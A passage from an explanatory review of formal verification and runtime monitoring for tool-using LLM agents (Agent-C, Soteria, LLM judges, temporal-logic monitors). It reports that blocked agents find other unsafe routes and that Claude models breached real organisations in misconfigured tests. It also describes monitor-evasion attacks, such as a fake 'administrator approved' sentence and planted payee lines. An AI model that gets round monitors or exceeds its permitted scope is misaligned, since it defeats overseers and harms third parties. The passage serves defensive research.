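where i is the invoice number. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together, tests a proposed call against the rule and the calls so far. AgentSpec waits for a complete proposal and then responds, while Agent-C also restricts what the language model can generate, so that the call complies when it comes out.

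The proofs use induction over the steps of a run, as do the braking proofs with a loop invariant. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent-C achieved perfect conformance on retail and airline customer service benchmarks.

Agent-C checks its rules before a call runs, so a rule can refer to the results of past calls but not to the result of the call being checked. It therefore cannot directly enforce "The account must not be overdrawn after a payment." The designer has to require the assistant to look up the balance first, and the rule then holds only if no other payment leaves the account between the lookup and the payment. CIRCA's designers faced the same problem when someone could walk into a building after the sensors had reported it empty.

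### Soteria: verifying the plan first

Blocking a tool call prevents a breach but may leave the agent halfway through a task with no permitted way to finish it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the agent write a complete plan and verify it before calling any tool. This revives Weld and Etzioni's approach, with a language model as the planner.

The plan is a graph, with tool calls on its arrows and conditions that decide which arrow the agent takes. Suppose the purchasing assistant plans to look up an invoice, pay it at once if it is under €500, and ask for approval first if it is over €500. An automated verifier named Dafny checks three things:

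1. *Tool contracts.* Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition. If "pay" requires a positive amount, the verifier must be able to derive from the earlier steps that the amount is positive.
2. *Progress.* Some arrow must be available in every situation. An invoice for exactly €500 fits neither condition, so this plan can get stuck.
3. *Policy.* The verifier adds an imaginary log of all calls to the plan and checks the rules on every path. Here, an invoice under €500 leads to a payment with no approval in the log, so the plan breaks the rule.

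The planner receives these errors and repairs the plan, retrying up to eight times. It can also use pre-verified partial plans for standard procedures. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with these partial plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The agent may still depart from the plan, or the retries may run out. A monitor therefore checks each call against the contracts and rules, and blocks any call that violates them. The agent can then consult the plan for another way to continue.

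He, Desai and colleagues ran 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four language models. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks completed and the second the share completed without a breach:

| Benchmark | Tasks | No guardrail | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 50 | 64% / 52% | 62% / 56% | 88% / 88% |
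| Retail service | 114 | 54% / 47% | 45% / 38% | 90% / 90% |
| Files and documents | 43 | 30% / 12% | 28% / 9% | 19% / 19% |

Soteria had no breaches with any of the models, but its monitor blocks any call that would break the formal rules, and the researchers counted breaches of those same rules. While auditing the results, they also corrected some rules and added missing ones. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence for the method, since the design does not guarantee it. On the files benchmark, however, the agent completed fewer tasks overall with Soteria than with no guardrail, though it completed more without a breach.

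In a test with parts of the system switched off, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini with unverified plans had 13 breaches on the airline tasks. Verifying the plans reduced this to 10, and only the monitor brought it to zero. Most of the safety therefore comes from the monitor, while the plans mainly help the agent finish its work.

The monitor's running time is negligible, but planning costs money. An airline task using Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail, because the agent makes a new plan after every message from the customer. On the files benchmark, where one plan is enough, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

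The proof shows that every run following a fully verified plan obeys the rules, provided that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If a tool's result contradicts its contract, the monitor aborts the task, but the call has already happened.

Verified plans can also include duties that follow an action. One rule on the files benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't enforce this by blocking, but the verifier can check that every path to successful completion includes the read. As with "restore", the duty remains unfulfilled if the agent stops partway.

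### Blocked agents try something else

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. This limit matters much more for duties with a deadline and for finishing the task safely than for rules that forbid certain calls, which a gate can enforce one call at a time for as long as the agent runs.

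The survey describes a "verifier tax" on completed tasks. In one study of agents that handled transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding rests on a single study. They give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims. Soteria's results suggest that an agent with a fallback plan can avoid this loss.

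Ray measured the effect of blocking directly. He ran a small language-model agent through 949 episodes in which hidden instructions tried to misuse it, then repeated them with two different gates. In each gate, another language model judged the proposed calls:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 45 | 25.4% |
| lighter | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
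| stricter | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks by blocking more than three quarters of all calls. The lighter gate's reduction in successful attacks was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison on the same 389 tasks, the lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. The stricter gate prevented 34, and 5 others succeeded only when it was present.

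Blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so recordings of an agent without a gate can't be used to predict how safe it will be with one. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically until a gate blocks their first action, after which one stops and the other proposes a new violation.

### When a language model is the judge

Whether an amount exceeds €500 has a definite answer, but deciding whether an email contains patient data requires judgement, and designers often give that task to another language model. The chance that this model makes at least one error grows over a run, as small risks accumulate over successive time windows. If it has a 5% chance of missing each violation, independently of the others, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one in ten.

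A designer can test the judge on known violations and make it stricter until its chance of missing any one violation is below δ/H. This keeps the risk of a breach over H calls below δ. The method works for a judge of any quality, provided that the test violations resemble the real ones, but a poor judge may have to block everything.

Ray tried 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. When he required a miss rate of at most 5% for a single decision, every judge blocked all the instructions, because the sample was too small. Each test used half the violations, at most 18, and with that few the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/19, or 5.3%, even for a judge that catches all of them. At a limit of 10%, one of the better judges blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

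An attacker can also influence the text that the judge reads. Ray added a 16-token sentence claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, and the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges he tested this way. If such an attack can raise the miss rate by up to η, the bound on the risk over H calls grows from δ to δ + H·η. With 20 calls and an η of 1%, the bound rises by 20 percentage points.

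### What the monitor can know about the past

The purchasing rule depends on an earlier approval, so a monitor needs a record of that approval. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing recordings contain enough information to check such rules. They wrote five general rules in temporal logic, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as a deletion or a payment. They then ran an unmodified monitoring program over recordings from well-known benchmarks.

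The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of harmful sequences made up of individually harmless calls. On AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other data, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Only about half of the successful AgentDojo attacks triggered a rule before the final harmful call, while there was still time for a correction.

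The false alarms come largely from the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. A rule that requires earlier approval therefore flags every payment, and the temporal logic does no better than a list of risky tools. The recordings also lack timestamps. A rule such as "export patient data only within 24 hours of consent" should allow an export after 12 hours and forbid the same export after 48, but the two cases look the same in these recordings.

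Recordings can contain approvals if the agent's conversations allow for them. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the agent has to ask permission before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of the benchmark's runs.

Two rules that depend on earlier events could be tested. The first allows a payment only if the payee appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, it reduced false alarms on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection fell from 79% to 70%. The second allows an email only if the recipient appeared earlier as a contact, for example in the address book or calendar. On office tasks, it reduced false alarms from 15% to 11%, and detection fell from 43% to 39%. These comparisons included only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs, but false alarms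 also fell across hundreds of runs with other models.

Both rules have a serious weakness, because an attacker can write into the history. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an entry in a list of known payees or contacts. It reversed the verdict on 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs that the rules had flagged. They then changed the rules to accept a payee or recipient only if the name appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade the monitor.

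Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, an approval number, the source of the information and the state before and after the action. All their results come from replaying old runs, so they don't account for how an agent would react to an alarm.

### From written policy to formal rule

Hospitals write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them. The sentence "Staff must approve payments" could become any of these rules:

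| Formal rule | What it lets through |
|---|---|
| some approval comes before every payment | one approval in January permits every later payment |
| an approval of the same invoice comes before its payment | the assistant can change the amount or the account after the approval |
| an approval of the same invoice, amount and account comes before the payment | the assistant can pay the same invoice twice |

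A monitor can enforce a wrong rule perfectly, and a proof for that rule is just as valid as a proof for the right one. Such errors are hard to notice because the rule looks formal and passes every syntax check. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a standard planning language had the right meaning.

Rules for monitors may be easier to write than whole planning problems. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. For the household robot, 95.6% of the actions the rules flagged were dangerous, but they caught only 71% of the dangerous actions. In driving, the rules prevented a breach in five of eight scenarios. Newer models probably do better, but a missing rule is still harder to detect than a false alarm because it produces no alert.

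For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules, and the researchers then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark, which is reasonable for a policy that many tasks share. The method still relies on careful reading, which can miss mistakes, as the later corrections show.

A rule can also fail because it is matched to the wrong tools. The first version of Kekatos and colleagues' program recognised approvals by loofor terms such as "ack", short for "acknowledge", so it counted tools with the messaging service Slack in their names as approvals. After they corrected this and a similar mistake, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

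Designers would like to catch some of these errors automatically, for example by testing whether a rule can ever apply. Ray proves that no program can perform this test for every rule if the rule language includes two counters that can go down as well as up. The test is possible for a more limited language whose counters only increase, which still covers spending limits, logging in before access, and a ban on messages after the user withdraws permission.

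### Where the agent is acting

A correct rule can still rest on a false assumption about the agent's surroundings. For example, a rule that permits attacks inside a test environment gives no protection if the environment is not sealed off from real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

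Bensalem and colleagues argue that agents need a separate check for such assumptions. They distinguish three conditions by when a program can check them. It can compare a plan with the user's request and the policy before the agent has observed anything. It can check whether the agent may work in its surroundings only after observing them, and it has to check whether a robot's movements are safe while the robot is moving. In their example, a care robot has permission to visit three rooms, but one is closed for a medical procedure, which the program could not have discovered from the plan alone.

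Bensalem and colleagues conclude that three separately certified layers are necessary. The argument about timing is convincing, but whether it requires three layers is less clear. One program that ran a check at each stage would have the same information, and they would count it as containing the three layers.

Their design does give a simple bound for the whole system. If the layers fail with probabilities of at most a, b and c, then

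P(all three conditions hold) ≥ 1 − (a + b + c),

whether or not the failures are related. With 1% for each layer, the total is at least 97%. The difficulty is to find a, b and c for a real agent. Bensalem and colleagues list this among the open problems, because the steps of an agent's run depend on one another and its surroundings change after the tests.
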